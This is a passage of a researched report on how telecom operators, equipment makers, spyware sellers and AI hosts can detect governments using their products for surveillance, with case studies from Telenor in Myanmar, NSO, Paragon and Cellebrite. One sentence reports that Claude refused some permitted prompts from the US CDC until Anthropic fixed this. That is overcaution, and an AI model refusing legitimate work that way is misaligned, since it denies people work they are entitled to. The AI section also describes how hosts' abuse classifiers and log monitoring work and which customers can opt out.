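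An operator usually knows when an agency has connected to its network, because the agency needs space, power and a link to its equipment. TeliaSonera's subsidiaries were therefore in a position to know that the state could listen, even if they couldn't know to whom. The company, since renamed Telia Company, now has a policy on government demands that could seriously harm users' privacy or freedom of expression. The policy lists demands for unrestricted real-time access to a network as "mass surveillance". Under that policy, the demand for access would be enough for an operator to raise the alarm, without identifying any victims.

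In 2013 Swedish radio reported, without giving a source, that the Georgian authorities could monitor 21,000 mobile phones, about a third of them on TeliaSonera's local network, Geocell. The month before, an adviser to the European Union had found that surveillance without a court's permission was systematic in Georgia. Neither the figures nor the finding came from the operator.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

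The company that makes the equipment may be even further from its use. In 2008, Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture of Nokia and Siemens, supplied Iran's state-controlled phone company with a monitoring centre, equipment that officers use to receive, store and search intercepted calls. The Wall Street Journal reported the sale in June 2009, during protests in Iran over a disputed presidential election. Early accounts described a system for inspecting internet traffic, and in 2012 Freedom House was still calling it an internet monitoring system. The company said the centre could monitor only local phone calls.

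Even by its own account, the company knew when it made the sale that the customer answered to the Iranian state, that the country had a long record of jailing dissidents, and that the product had no purpose except interception. It couldn't know whom the officers would choose to monitor, and by the time of the protests it had sold the business unit that made monitoring centres.

In June 2010 a Nokia Siemens executive, Barry French, told a European Parliament hearing that there were credible reports of Iran using phone monitoring to suppress dissent. He conceded that the company should have understood the situation better beforehand. That year the jailed Iranian journalist Isa Saharkhiz sued the company in the United States, alleging that officials had used its equipment to track him. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit before a court tested the claim, so nobody publicly established whether the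 equipment led to his arrest. As with the allegations about Cisco in China, the seller had reason to refuse the sale before anyone could identify a victim.

French considered the ability to intercept calls a normal part of a phone network, which most governments require, but thought monitoring centres raised human rights problems that his company was poorly equipped to handle. This distinction still shapes Nokia's rules. Nokia sells "passive" interception functions that meet international standards, and rules out "active" technology that stores, processes or analyses the intercepted data (Nokia, 2025).

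### Telenor leaves Myanmar

Telenor, whose majority owner is the Norwegian state, ran a large mobile network in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. The new military government sent it demands for information about particular customers, so Telenor knew who was asking and about whom without having to detect anything.

According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar civil society groups and victims of post-coup repression seek damages*, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in August 2025 that Telenor's subsidiary had given customers' personal data to the junta. The plaintiffs say the shared data included names, addresses, Facebook and bank accounts, locations and call logs, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar clients sue Norway’s Telenor for giving data to junta*.

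One of the customers was Zay Yar Thaw, a hip hop artist who had become an opposition politician. SOMO, a Dutch research group that supports the lawsuit, reports in *The Telenor Myanmar scandal* that the army arrested and executed him after Telenor handed over his call log, contacts and location. SOMO also reports that another activist, Ko Ye, asked Telenor in writing to delete his data, and that Telenor refused.

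Telenor said in 2021 that one reason for selling its Myanmar business was pressure from the authorities to activate interception equipment. The buyer acquired the network along with its customer records, so Telenor no longer handed over records itself, but it also lost any chance to refuse. SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar* describes the buyer as closely linked to the junta and recounts the complaint SOMO filed in 2021 for 474 Myanmar civil society groups under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies.

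In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, brought a class action against Telenor in Norway. It represents more than 1,200 people, according to DVB's *Telenor faces lawsuit over claims it exposed Myanmar customers’ data* (2026). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit* reports that the suit seeks €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor shared, or about €11 million for 1,200 people. The plaintiffs allege that Telenor knew Myanmar's army might use the data for repression and in some cases explicitly recommended compliance. Telenor says that the law required it to comply, that refusing could have endangered its employees, and that the claim is unlikely to succeed. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

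Leaving poses a different risk for a compute provider. When Unit 8200 left Azure, it took its files with it. But a provider that sells a local data centre could hand the new owner records that newspapers, clinics and activists had entrusted to it. The provider would need to delete or move those records before the sale.

### How Ericsson and Nokia screen sales

Ericsson estimates that its networks carry half of the world's mobile 5G traffic outside China, and it checks all sales opportunities against set criteria for human rights risk. Specialists then assess those that raise concerns. Ericsson groups the questions under four headings:

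- **Product:** how much personal data may the system process, and who can reach it?
- **Purpose:** what does the customer intend to do with it, and in what setting?
- **Customer:** what kind of organisation is it, and who owns it?
- **Country:** how well does the country protect privacy and free expression, is there a conflict, and do the courts work?

The specialists recommend going ahead with the deal, going ahead with conditions, or dropping it. The sales organisation decides, but a risk committee may review the most sensitive cases.

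Nokia considers the country's record, the type of customer and the intended use, and uses an outside assessor's country ratings. Senior managers must approve or refuse the riskier cases. Nokia (2026) says it bases decisions on human rights risk rather than commercial considerations. On paper, Nokia's reviewers therefore have more power than Ericsson's, whose recommendations go back to the people trying to make the sale.

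Both companies have published results. The Nokia figures come from Nokia's *Norwegian Transparency Act Statement 2024* (2024).

| Outcome | Ericsson 2023 (895 cases) | Ericsson 2024 (1,081 cases) | Ericsson 2025 (1,244 cases) | Nokia 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 252 (28%) | 266 (25%) | 316 (25%) | 63% |
| Conditions | 636 (71%) | 813 (75%) | 922 (74%) | 33% |
| Advised against or refused | 7 (0.8%) | 2 (0.2%) | 6 (0.5%) | 4% |

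Over the three years, Ericsson's specialists advised against 15 of 3,220 cases, or about one in 215. Nokia refused a larger share, but the companies may select cases for review differently, so Nokia isn't necessarily stricter. The 2025 cases covered about 22% of the business Ericsson proposed to customers that year. A low refusal rate could mean that salespeople drop deals they expect to be refused before those deals are counted, or that reviewers are reluctant to block sales.

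The conditions probably matter more than the refusals. In one 2025 case, an operator wanted a mobile network that could also collect, link and store subscribers' data for the authorities. The specialists recommended selling the network without those functions. In another case, an operator wanted to connect Ericsson's equipment to another company's product for law enforcement access. The specialists recommended allowing access only with a valid warrant. Ericsson can enforce the first condition by leaving the functions out, but the second depends on what the operator and the police do afterwards.

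A company's rules can also change. Nokia (2023) promised not to pursue direct business with intelligence agencies on active surveillance or interception. Its December 2025 policy does not repeat that sentence. It still bans "active" interception products, but this restricts what Nokia sells rather than who can buy from it.

### Misuse after an approved sale

Screening results show how often reviewers saw a risk before a sale, but almost nothing about how often they were right. Neither Nokia nor Ericsson seems to publish the number of approved sales that later led to surveillance abuses. Nokia has published anonymised examples of its reviews, one of which ended in a phased exit. Ericsson said it received no reports of severe harm to users through its channels in 2025. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because people under surveillance rarely know they are being watched, let alone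 who made the equipment.

Outsiders have tended to expose the known cases. In 2011 Bloomberg reported that interrogators in Bahrain had confronted a detained activist with transcripts of his text messages, and he learned of the interception only through them. People with knowledge of the companies told Bloomberg that the interception equipment came from Siemens and that Nokia Siemens Networks had maintained it.

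Sellers can review a sale again when new concerns arise. Ericsson (2024) said that reports from civil society, internal information or a war can prompt it to review existing business, and that the conflict in Gaza had led it to look more closely at its presence in the region. In 2025 it added a channel for analysing requests that might harm human rights on networks it runs for customers. This could help more than another check before the sale, because an engineer who runs a network may see the request to block a website or shut down a service. Ericsson and Nokia also undergo outside assessments through the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, campaigners, academics and investors.

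A seller can also influence the operator's staff by training them. IHRB's *Digital Dangers* (2014), based on a researcher's week at Ericsson's headquarters, stresses teaching staff to use interception systems correctly. Training may prevent mistakes, but it won't stop a government from forcing the operator to comply by threatening its licence.

### Which compute leases resemble a wiretap warrant?

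A phone company's customer is usually the person under surveillance, while a compute provider's customer is often the state itself. The state has to go through a phone operator or around it to reach the person it is watching, but it needs no warrant to use servers it already rents, so an ordinary compute lease starts out closer to direct access.

| Compute arrangement | Nearest telecom equivalent | What the provider can count or question |
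|---|---|---|
| Engineers build or change a system at the customer's request | Warrant-based interception | Each request, and often its purpose |
| Managed face matching or transcription | Partly warrant-based | The amount of use and requests for higher limits, but not whose faces or calls |
| Bare or virtual machine | Direct access | Hours, storage and traffic, but not individual searches |
| Isolated government cloud on the customer's premises | Equipment sale | What it installed, and what visiting engineers notice |

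Even with the managed service, the compute provider learns less than a telecom operator does from a warrant. The operator's cleared staff know which line they are tapping and which agency asked. The provider could require the customer to attach a case number to each search, but it would have to trust that the numbers were real.

Some customer requests should prompt a compute provider to ask questions before any abuse is visible, as a demand for a direct connection should for a telecom company. A security agency might ask to move from ordinary storage to an isolated cloud, or insist that only its own cleared employees may support the system. Such requests often have legitimate security reasons, but they also reduce what the provider can learn later, so it should ask about purpose before it agrees.

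A compute provider has an advantage over a phone company because it may keep a foreign customer's data in another country, where the customer's government has much less power over it. Microsoft, for example, kept such data in the Netherlands. Vodafone said it could not refuse a country's lawful demands, because the government could take away its licence and its local staff could go to prison. Google and Amazon gave up some of this advantage when they agreed to serve Israel from data centres inside the country.

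## Who found the abuses of exported spyware, the sellers or outsiders?

Outsiders exposed nearly every known abuse of exported spyware, mostly by examining victims' phones. Spyware sellers are in a similar position to compute providers. They supply police and intelligence agencies with powerful tools and say they can't see what the agencies collect, but their contracts let them act against misuse.

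Five sellers account for most of the best-documented cases. Hacking Team, from Milan, and two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Paragon, sold software that takes over a phone or computer remotely. Cellebrite, also Israeli, makes equipment that police use to unlock a phone they have seized and copy its contents. Sandvine, a Canadian company, made network equipment that can block or redirect internet traffic. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab did most of the investigating.

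| Seller and customer | Sale | Who found the abuse, and how | Time from sale to discovery | What the seller did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, Ethiopia | 2012 | Citizen Lab, from infected files sent to exiled journalists | About 2 years | Suspended the account in 2015, after a second report |
| Hacking Team, Sudan | 2012 | Citizen Lab traced servers in 2014; a hacker leaked the invoices in 2015 | 2 to 3 years | Suspended service in late 2014 |
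| NSO, United Arab Emirates | About 2013 | Citizen Lab, from text messages that an activist forwarded in 2016 | About 3 years | Announced no action against the customer |
| NSO, Dubai | Not public | NSO and Citizen Lab each warned the victims' side on the same day in 2020 | Not known | Cut the customer off and ended the contract |
| NSO, Poland | 2017 | Citizen Lab, from opposition figures' phones in 2021 | About 4 years | Reportedly ended the licence |
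| Sandvine, Belarus | Not clear | Bloomberg, during the internet shutdown of 2020 | Not clear | Ended the contract after its own inquiry |
| Sandvine, Egypt | By 2018 | Citizen Lab, from redirected internet traffic in 2018 and 2023 | Not clear | Disputed the 2018 findings; agreed to leave after the US blacklisted it in 2024 |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | 2017 to 2021 | Amnesty, from traces on phones that police had handled | At least 3 years | Stopped use by "relevant customers" |
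| Paragon, Italy | December 2023 | WhatsApp, from suspicious activity on its service in October 2024 | 10 months | Suspended the service, then ended the contracts |
| Cellebrite, Russia | Before March 2021 | Citizen Lab, in evidence published in 2026 | More than 5 years | Had already stopped sales |

This record is biased towards outsiders, because they publish what they find and sellers rarely name customers they have dropped. Sellers may have caught other abusers without announcing it. But they have had good reason to advertise such successes, and the Dubai case is the only one in the table where the seller seems to have reached the victims as early as anyone else.

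Sellers that knew about an abuse didn't always stop selling to the customer. In Hacking Team emails that a hacker published in 2015, managers discussed Ethiopia's use of the software against journalists largely as clumsiness that had embarrassed the company, and weighed it against the money a contract renewal would bring.

In Poland, the fullest evidence came from the customer's side after a change of government. Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that in December 2026 prosecutors said they had charged nine people over the use of NSO's Pegasus spyware. The justice minister alleged that a former national prosecutor had received weekly reports on a lawyer's private conversations. Victims elsewhere have had less success, and *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes years of legal battles in Europe, with governments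 citing national security.

### What can a seller check?

Sellers have several ways to control a customer, but only some of them reveal anything about its targets.

| Control | What the seller learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log on the customer's server | Which numbers the customer attacked, and when | The customer has to let the seller see it |
| Audit clause | Whether the customer will cooperate | The seller can only punish a refusal |
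| Blocked countries | Nothing, though it prevents some attacks | Doesn't protect a government's own citizens |
| Licence expiry | Whether the customer wants to continue | Abuse can go on until the licence ends |
| Remote shutdown | Nothing | Works only if the tool depends on the seller's servers |

A log is useful only if the customer can't quietly edit it. One standard protection is to attach a short code to each entry, computed from that entry and the previous code:

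code(n) = H(code(n − 1), entry(n))

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. If an officer deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. An officer with full control of the server could recompute them all, so the seller would also need to keep a copy of the latest code. The seller could not learn anything about the targets from that code. Neither NSO nor Paragon seems to have published enough detail to show whether its logs work this way.

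A seller can be slow to act even with good evidence. In December 2024, Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) documented Serbian police and intelligence officers using Cellebrite's tools on activists and journalists, alongside a Serbian spyware program called NoviSpy. About ten weeks later, Cellebrite said it had investigated each claim and found it appropriate to stop the customers concerned from using its products, as Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) recounts. Amnesty International also found that during those ten weeks, on 25 December, the authorities had used a Cellebrite product to break into a student activist's phone.

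It is unclear how much Cellebrite could see for itself. Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) claims that the company has access to its technology in Serbia and confirmed the misuse. Cellebrite's own statement didn't go that far. If Cellebrite did have such access, its failure to act before Amnesty published is harder to excuse.

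Ending sales doesn't disable equipment that a customer already has. Cellebrite said in March 2021 that it would stop selling to Russia. *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* (Krapiva and Oribhabor, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab has confirmed evidence that, after the announcement, Russian authorities used a Cellebrite tool on the activist Andrey Pivovarov.

Sellers may not know who the end customer is. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the trade and their lack of transparency as a gap in current policy. Cloud resellers create a similar problem for identity checks.

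### NSO's claim to see nothing

In its first transparency report, in 2021, NSO said that it did not operate Pegasus, could not see how customers used it and collected no information about whom they monitored. Third Way, an American think tank, says a similar claim by spyware sellers "may strain credulity".

NSO's other statements suggest that it can learn a lot about how customers used its spyware after the fact. In the same report, NSO said it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, and that customers had to provide their logs on request. In 2022 it told a European Parliament inquiry that its customers targeted roughly 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. In 2021 its compliance chief said on television that the French president had definitely not been a target. If NSO has no visibility into its customers' targeting, it could only have known that by checking logs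 or asking them.

On 5 August 2020, an NSO manager phoned Cherie Blair, a lawyer who advised the company, to warn that a customer might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyer. A Citizen Lab researcher was independently warning the princess's legal team. NSO could therefore identify particular victims, but what first prompted it to look isn't public.

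In the lawsuit it brought in 2019, WhatsApp made the stronger claim that NSO ran much of the attack itself. WhatsApp had found NSO's software sending malicious messages through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones. According to court filings, a customer only had to enter a phone number and start the installation, and NSO's system did the rest. NSO replied that the system was "operated solely by our clients" and that its employees could not see the intelligence gathered, Starks reports.

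Both descriptions could be partly true. NSO's servers could deliver the spyware without any employee reading the stolen messages, just as a cloud company runs a transcription service without reading the transcripts. But a company that runs the delivery servers can at least count attacks and refuse some of them. In December 2024 a US judge found NSO liable for the hacking and penalised it for failing to hand over Pegasus's source code, so the court never fully learned what the company could see. According to testimony in the case, NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse.

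NSO said it had suspended or ended six customers' accounts in 2022 and 2023, but its January 2026 report gave no such totals. The company has never published enough for outsiders to tell how many of its investigations began with its own checks.

In December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government had collected. He published no technical evidence, and NSO did not answer Starks' questions. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery and relay servers and monitoring customers' systems, which is less than full access to the intelligence. Amnesty had earlier found evidence that another seller, Intellexa, could still connect remotely to its customers' systems. If sellers have this access, they have a way to detect abuse, despite telling the public they don't. They could also use it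 to spy on their customers, which may be the main reason they deny having it.

### Paragon and the Italian logs

Paragon marketed itself as the ethical alternative to NSO. Its dispute with Italy is the best public example of what happens when a seller wants to check a customer's logs.

Italy's foreign intelligence agency signed a contract for Paragon's Graphite spyware in December 2023 and began using it the next month. The domestic agency had a contract on similar terms. The *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) by COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies, says that the contract banned using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. It also ruled out targets from certain countries, but not Italy, so a foreign customer could attack Italian phones.

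The attack needed no action from the victim. The attacker added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file, and the phone installed the spyware while generating a preview of the document. WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, identified the flaw on 11 December and fixed it six days later. At the end of January 2025 it warned the users it thought Graphite had targeted, including 61 in Europe, seven of whom had Italian numbers. WhatsApp doesn't verify its users' identities, so it couldn't say how many were journalists. One who came forward was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage.

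Graphite keeps two records, both on the customer's servers. A database holds what the operator collected, and an audit register lists every operation and every login, including maintenance visits by Paragon. COPASIR reports that the customer can delete material from the database but not from the register, and that Paragon said it could not see the targets or their data. The committee later warns in the same report that agencies cannot erase data from such systems without the supplier's help. These statements about deletion are hard to reconcile, which matters to anyone relying on a search that finds nothing.

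The committee visited both agencies on 7 May 2025, searched the database and the register for Cancellato's number, and found nothing. It concluded that Italian intelligence had not used Graphite on him. Osservatorio Nessuno (2025), an Italian digital rights group, questioned whether the committee had simply trusted what the program displayed.

Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered Italy's government and parliament a way to verify whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it cancelled the contracts after Italy declined (LaPresse, 2025). In a statement ten days later, Paragon said it had cancelled them over suspected misuse beyond the terms of the contract (LaPresse, 2025).

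Italian intelligence sources gave a different account in Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy’s intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*. They said both sides had agreed to suspend Graphite on 14 February, and that Italy had rejected the log inspection months earlier as "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology". They added that letting a foreign company into the system would have damaged the agencies' reputation among their partners. Il Sole 24 Ore also reports the agencies' position that the decision to terminate came after the suspension. Italy's intelligence committee voted to reserve the right to declassify its hearing with Paragon.

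Italy had some reason to object, because an inspector from Paragon could have seen other, legitimate operations, and Italy would have had to trust the company about what it copied. But the refusal meant that the only evidence about the agencies came from their own equipment. An independent inspector might have satisfied both sides.

Prosecutors later confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone. Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) presents this as support for the lab's forensic finding that the spyware was Graphite. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’*, the prosecutors found no evidence linking the attack to the domestic intelligence agency. But they noted that it took place in the early hours of 14 December 2024, as did two other attacks, and that all three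 might belong to one campaign.

The committee may therefore have found nothing because a different customer attacked Cancellato, or because the records were incomplete. Probably only Paragon knows all its customers and could ask each of them to search for his number, and it does not seem to have said whether it did. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* identified a second Fanpage journalist as a target.

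Even a perfect log would not have settled the other Italian cases. The agencies acknowledged targeting Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea. They argued that they had kept to the contract because they targeted the two over possible links to irregular immigration, not for being human rights activists. The committee accepted this. Paragon would have found two phone numbers in the log and still had to judge the agencies' reasons, as a cloud provider would with the Delhi police.

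By August 2026 the committee had looked into further cases involving journalists and well-known business figures. COPASIR's *Relazione sull’attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026) says the government supplied information and confirmed that the agencies had followed the law.

The committee also proposed that a state body check whether surveillance is lawful before a messaging company warns the target. This would protect genuine investigations, but it would have made WhatsApp wait for an Italian authority's check before warning the people whose phones Italy had hacked.

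### How Amazon came to shut down NSO's accounts

Spyware sellers also lease computing, and in 2021 Amnesty showed that Amazon was one of NSO's providers. Its researchers worked roughly like this:

1. They examined more than 60 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list of people of possible interest to NSO's customers.
2. On the infected phones they found traces of unusual programs and of connections to particular web addresses.
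3. They compared the times and names across phones to separate Pegasus from ordinary software.
4. They searched the internet for other servers set up in the same distinctive way.

One infected phone sent information to an address behind CloudFront, Amazon's service for delivering web content from servers near the user. Anyone watching the phone's traffic would have seen it connecting to Amazon. Computing's *Pegasus spyware* reports Amnesty's finding that NSO favoured European data centres run by American hosting companies.

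Amnesty told Amazon about its findings in May 2021, according to The Wire, and published them on 18 July. The next day Amazon said it had shut down the "relevant infrastructure and accounts" (Cox, 2021, *Amazon shuts down infrastructure linked to NSO Group following Pegasus project findings*). Amazon said it had acted quickly once it learned of the activity but didn't give a date, so it may have acted in May or waited for the publicity. WhatsApp's 2019 complaint had already named Amazon among the companies whose servers NSO used.

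Amazon could act without reading NSO's data because Amnesty supplied an address that Amazon could match to an account using its own records. Before that, the account probably looked like the back end of a mobile app, receiving small amounts of encrypted traffic from scattered phones. A provider could also use published technical details to search its whole network for similar servers. This would take little work and produce far fewer false alarms than guessing at surveillance from power readings.

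Citizen Lab used a comparable method on Paragon. Working from a tip about a single server, its researchers developed "fingerprints" for the company's infrastructure and mapped servers around the world. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) found that these included cloud servers probably rented by Paragon or its customers. A provider that recognised such a server would know that it carried spyware, but not whether the agency using it had a warrant. The provider could still shut the server down, because hosting contracts ordinarily forbid breaking into phones, whoever the victim is.

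This kind of forensics depends on the traces that spyware leaves on the victim's phone. Recording a call from the phone network and storing it on Azure leaves nothing on the caller's phone, so no laboratory could have found Unit 8200's archive by examining Palestinians' phones. Outside reports on cloud customers therefore depend more on leaks.

### Export licensing as a way to detect abuse

Export licensing requires a government to consider a sale before it happens. Article 5 of the EU's current rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), which date from 2021, covers surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list. A government can require a licence by telling the exporter that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that becomes aware of such an intended use through its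 own due diligence must notify the authorities, who then decide whether the export needs a licence. Member states may also require notification from exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

In guidelines issued in October 2024, the European Commission tells exporters to examine what a product can do, who will receive it and how they might misuse it, and to plan how to reduce the risk. It interprets "aware" as actual knowledge, not just knowing that a risk exists. An exporter that checks thoroughly is therefore more likely to have to report its own sale to the authorities. There seems to be no public case in which such a report stopped a sale.

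Since October 2020, US Commerce Department policy has directed officials to consider human rights when licensing exports of nearly all controlled goods, including those controlled for other reasons. The department can also blacklist a foreign company, which means suppliers need a licence to send it American products. It blacklisted NSO in 2021, Intellexa in 2023 and Sandvine in February 2024. Sandvine then promised to leave 56 countries, and the department removed it from the list that October. Few other measures have changed a seller's business as much, but the department acted after outsiders had published their evidence.

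Governments seldom refuse a licence. In 2017 journalists led by the Dutch outlet De Correspondent counted 317 approvals and 14 refusals for surveillance exports from 17 EU countries, a refusal rate of about 4%. Around 2020 the US Commerce Department denied a little over 1% of licence applications for all kinds of goods and returned about 13% without a decision. As with Ericsson's reviews, companies may not apply when they expect a refusal.

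Licensing authorities can also reopen a decision. Italy placed extra controls on Hacking Team in 2014 over possible repression, relaxed them after the company lobbied, and revoked its general export licence in 2016, after the leak. A government may also want the sale for its own reasons. Israel's defence ministry approved Pegasus exports to the states that later abused the spyware. In November 2021 the ministry reportedly cut the list of countries eligible for Israeli cyber exports from 102 to 37.

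### Is leasing compute an export?

Under EU law, exporting includes sending software or technology outside the EU electronically, or making it available electronically to someone there. When an Israeli ministry rented storage in the Netherlands, the machines stayed there and Microsoft probably sent the ministry little controlled software. The storage would also fall outside Article 5, which covers products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. A managed face-matching service comes closer to being covered because it lets a foreign customer use specialised software, though the customer receives only the results. National authorities could reasonably disagree about whether that makes the software "available".

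Under the long-standing US view that renting out computing power is not an export, blacklisted companies could still rent it. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company blacklisted in 2019 over repression in Xinjiang, was renting access to advanced Nvidia chips that it could not buy. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule now covers some remote access by Chinese companies, but only to advanced chips.

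Another US rule does cover services. Americans need a licence to provide support that they know will help military intelligence agencies in a few countries, including China, Russia and Myanmar. An American provider that knowingly leased servers to Myanmar's military intelligence could break the law without exporting anything. In July 2024 the department proposed a similar restriction for foreign police and security services, which would have selected customers by what they do. It does not seem to have finalised the rule. The proposal covered only countries under a US arms embargo or listed as sponsors of terrorism, so it would not have applied to the agencies in Italy, Serbia or Israel.

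## Does a provider that runs the AI model see more?

A company that runs an AI model for its customers sees more than one that only rents them machines, because customers send it their questions and documents. When a police analyst asks a hosted model to summarise a protester's posts, the request may show who the protester is and why the police are interested. Companies that host models already check such requests for abuse. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found several people through these checks who were planning or documenting surveillance. But large customers, including governments, can often opt out of much of the checking.

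### From prompt to suspended account

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic describe roughly the same process, with variations between models:

1. The customer sends a prompt and the model produces an output. Classifiers score both for signs of forbidden use, and some can block the answer immediately.
2. The host stores some prompts and outputs for a set time. Depending on the model, it stores everything or only what the classifiers flagged.
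3. Automated tools search the stored material for patterns across many requests.
4. Authorised employees read flagged samples if the software can't settle the matter.
5. The host asks the customer for an explanation, and may then slow, suspend or close the account.

Comparing requests is important because a single request may look harmless. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, large-scale misuse such as state-sponsored espionage shows up only when classifiers are run across many requests. The same is probably true of surveillance. Anyone might ask a model to translate a voice message, but few customers need to translate thousands of strangers' messages every day.

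A classifier finds only what its designers built it to find. The main harm categories in Microsoft's standard filter are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and an intercepted call about a dentist's appointment contains none of them. To find mass interception, a host would need a classifier designed for it.

Some model makers at least forbid surveillance in detail, while the big clouds' policies are general. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics, communications or associations, and names face recognition and predictive policing as examples. It also bans using biometric data to infer people's race or religion. OpenAI's policy has been looser. According to a report relayed by Gizmodo in 2025, the policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave room for legal monitoring.

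A provider can also clear up a false alarm much faster by reading prompts than by using telemetry. Questioning the 3,070 customers that the hypothetical detector of repressive systems flagged would have taken about 6,100 hours. If a reviewer needed five minutes to read a sample of each customer's prompts, checking them all would take about 256 hours. However, employees would be reading the private work of thousands of innocent customers.

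### Which customers can opt out?

The companies' rules differ by model as well as by provider. The table draws on their documentation, including AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, on Amazon's service for hosted models, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Service | What the host stores to detect abuse | Who can get an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Customers with a separate master agreement, by default |
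| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Projects that the model's maker approves |
| Microsoft Azure | Samples of flagged prompts and outputs, with no stated period | Approved customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme |
| AWS Bedrock | Flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days | Eligible customers, on request |
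| OpenAI, direct | Logs that may include prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Customers that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic, direct | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Customers with a special agreement, with limits for the strongest models |

None of these companies rules out exemptions for governments, and Microsoft has encouraged them. In 2023 Microsoft recommended that government customers apply to have logging turned off, so that its commercial cloud would hold no record of their prompts. According to Microsoft documentation from July 2025, some abuse monitoring was not switched on in its separate cloud for US government agencies. Customers there were responsible for detecting their own misuse, although automatic content filters stayed on by default.

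OpenAI similarly makes customers with an exemption responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. An exemption is sometimes compulsory. For instance, a customer that wants OpenAI to store its content in India must first get approval for one of the reduced-monitoring options. OpenAI also lists no abuse-monitoring retention for its speech transcription and translation services, so if a security service sent intercepted calls there, OpenAI would have no stored prompts to review.

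Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want such exemptions. Government bodies may also need a different version of a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. But the rules favour size more than need. Microsoft considers exemptions only for customers that one of its account teams manages or that are in an eligible programme, so a small aid group is less likely to qualify than a defence ministry, although the ministry can do far more harm.

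Microsoft may still have software review an exempt customer's prompts as they arrive, without storing them. If Microsoft detects severe or repeated abuse, it can limit the customer's access and ask the customer to accept human review. A ministry that valued the service would then have to choose between being monitored and risking suspension. AWS may email a customer to ask how it is using a model, and can suspend a customer that doesn't answer. These powers let a provider do something close to the questioning that a weak signal justifies.

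In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring hosts to keep prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, even for customers that had previously stored nothing. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can temporarily avoid this while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the monitoring data on servers the customer controls. Anthropic's stated concern is the models' greater capability, particularly in hacking and biology, not state repression. The stored prompts could still help reveal repression if somebody designed the classifiers to look for it.

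Customers often use a model through another company's cloud, so the model's maker may not see their prompts. When a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, AWS stores the prompts and doesn't share them with Anthropic. AWS can check for breaches of Anthropic's policy as well as its own, but Anthropic has to rely on AWS to enforce the ban on surveillance in Anthropic's policy.

### Users who explained what they were building

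OpenAI's threat reports contain the clearest evidence that this kind of monitoring can expose repression. In February 2025 the company described a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to collect posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and other sites and look for calls to protest about human rights in China. Its operators claimed to send their findings to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents watching protests in countries such as the United States and Germany.

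In October 2025 OpenAI reported more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records to give early warning of Uyghurs' movements. Another asked for project plans and publicity for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total covers every kind of misuse, including scams and hacking, and only a few cases involved surveillance.

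A third report, in February 2026, described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against critics of the government. These files mentioned hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. In one operation, staff had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident living in America.

In each case OpenAI learned the purpose from what users typed or uploaded. The Uyghur proposal contained nearly everything that a provider in the Delhi case could not see: whose data went in, where it came from and what the police would do with a match. OpenAI also found these projects itself, whereas outsiders exposed most of the abuses of cloud storage, phone networks and spyware.

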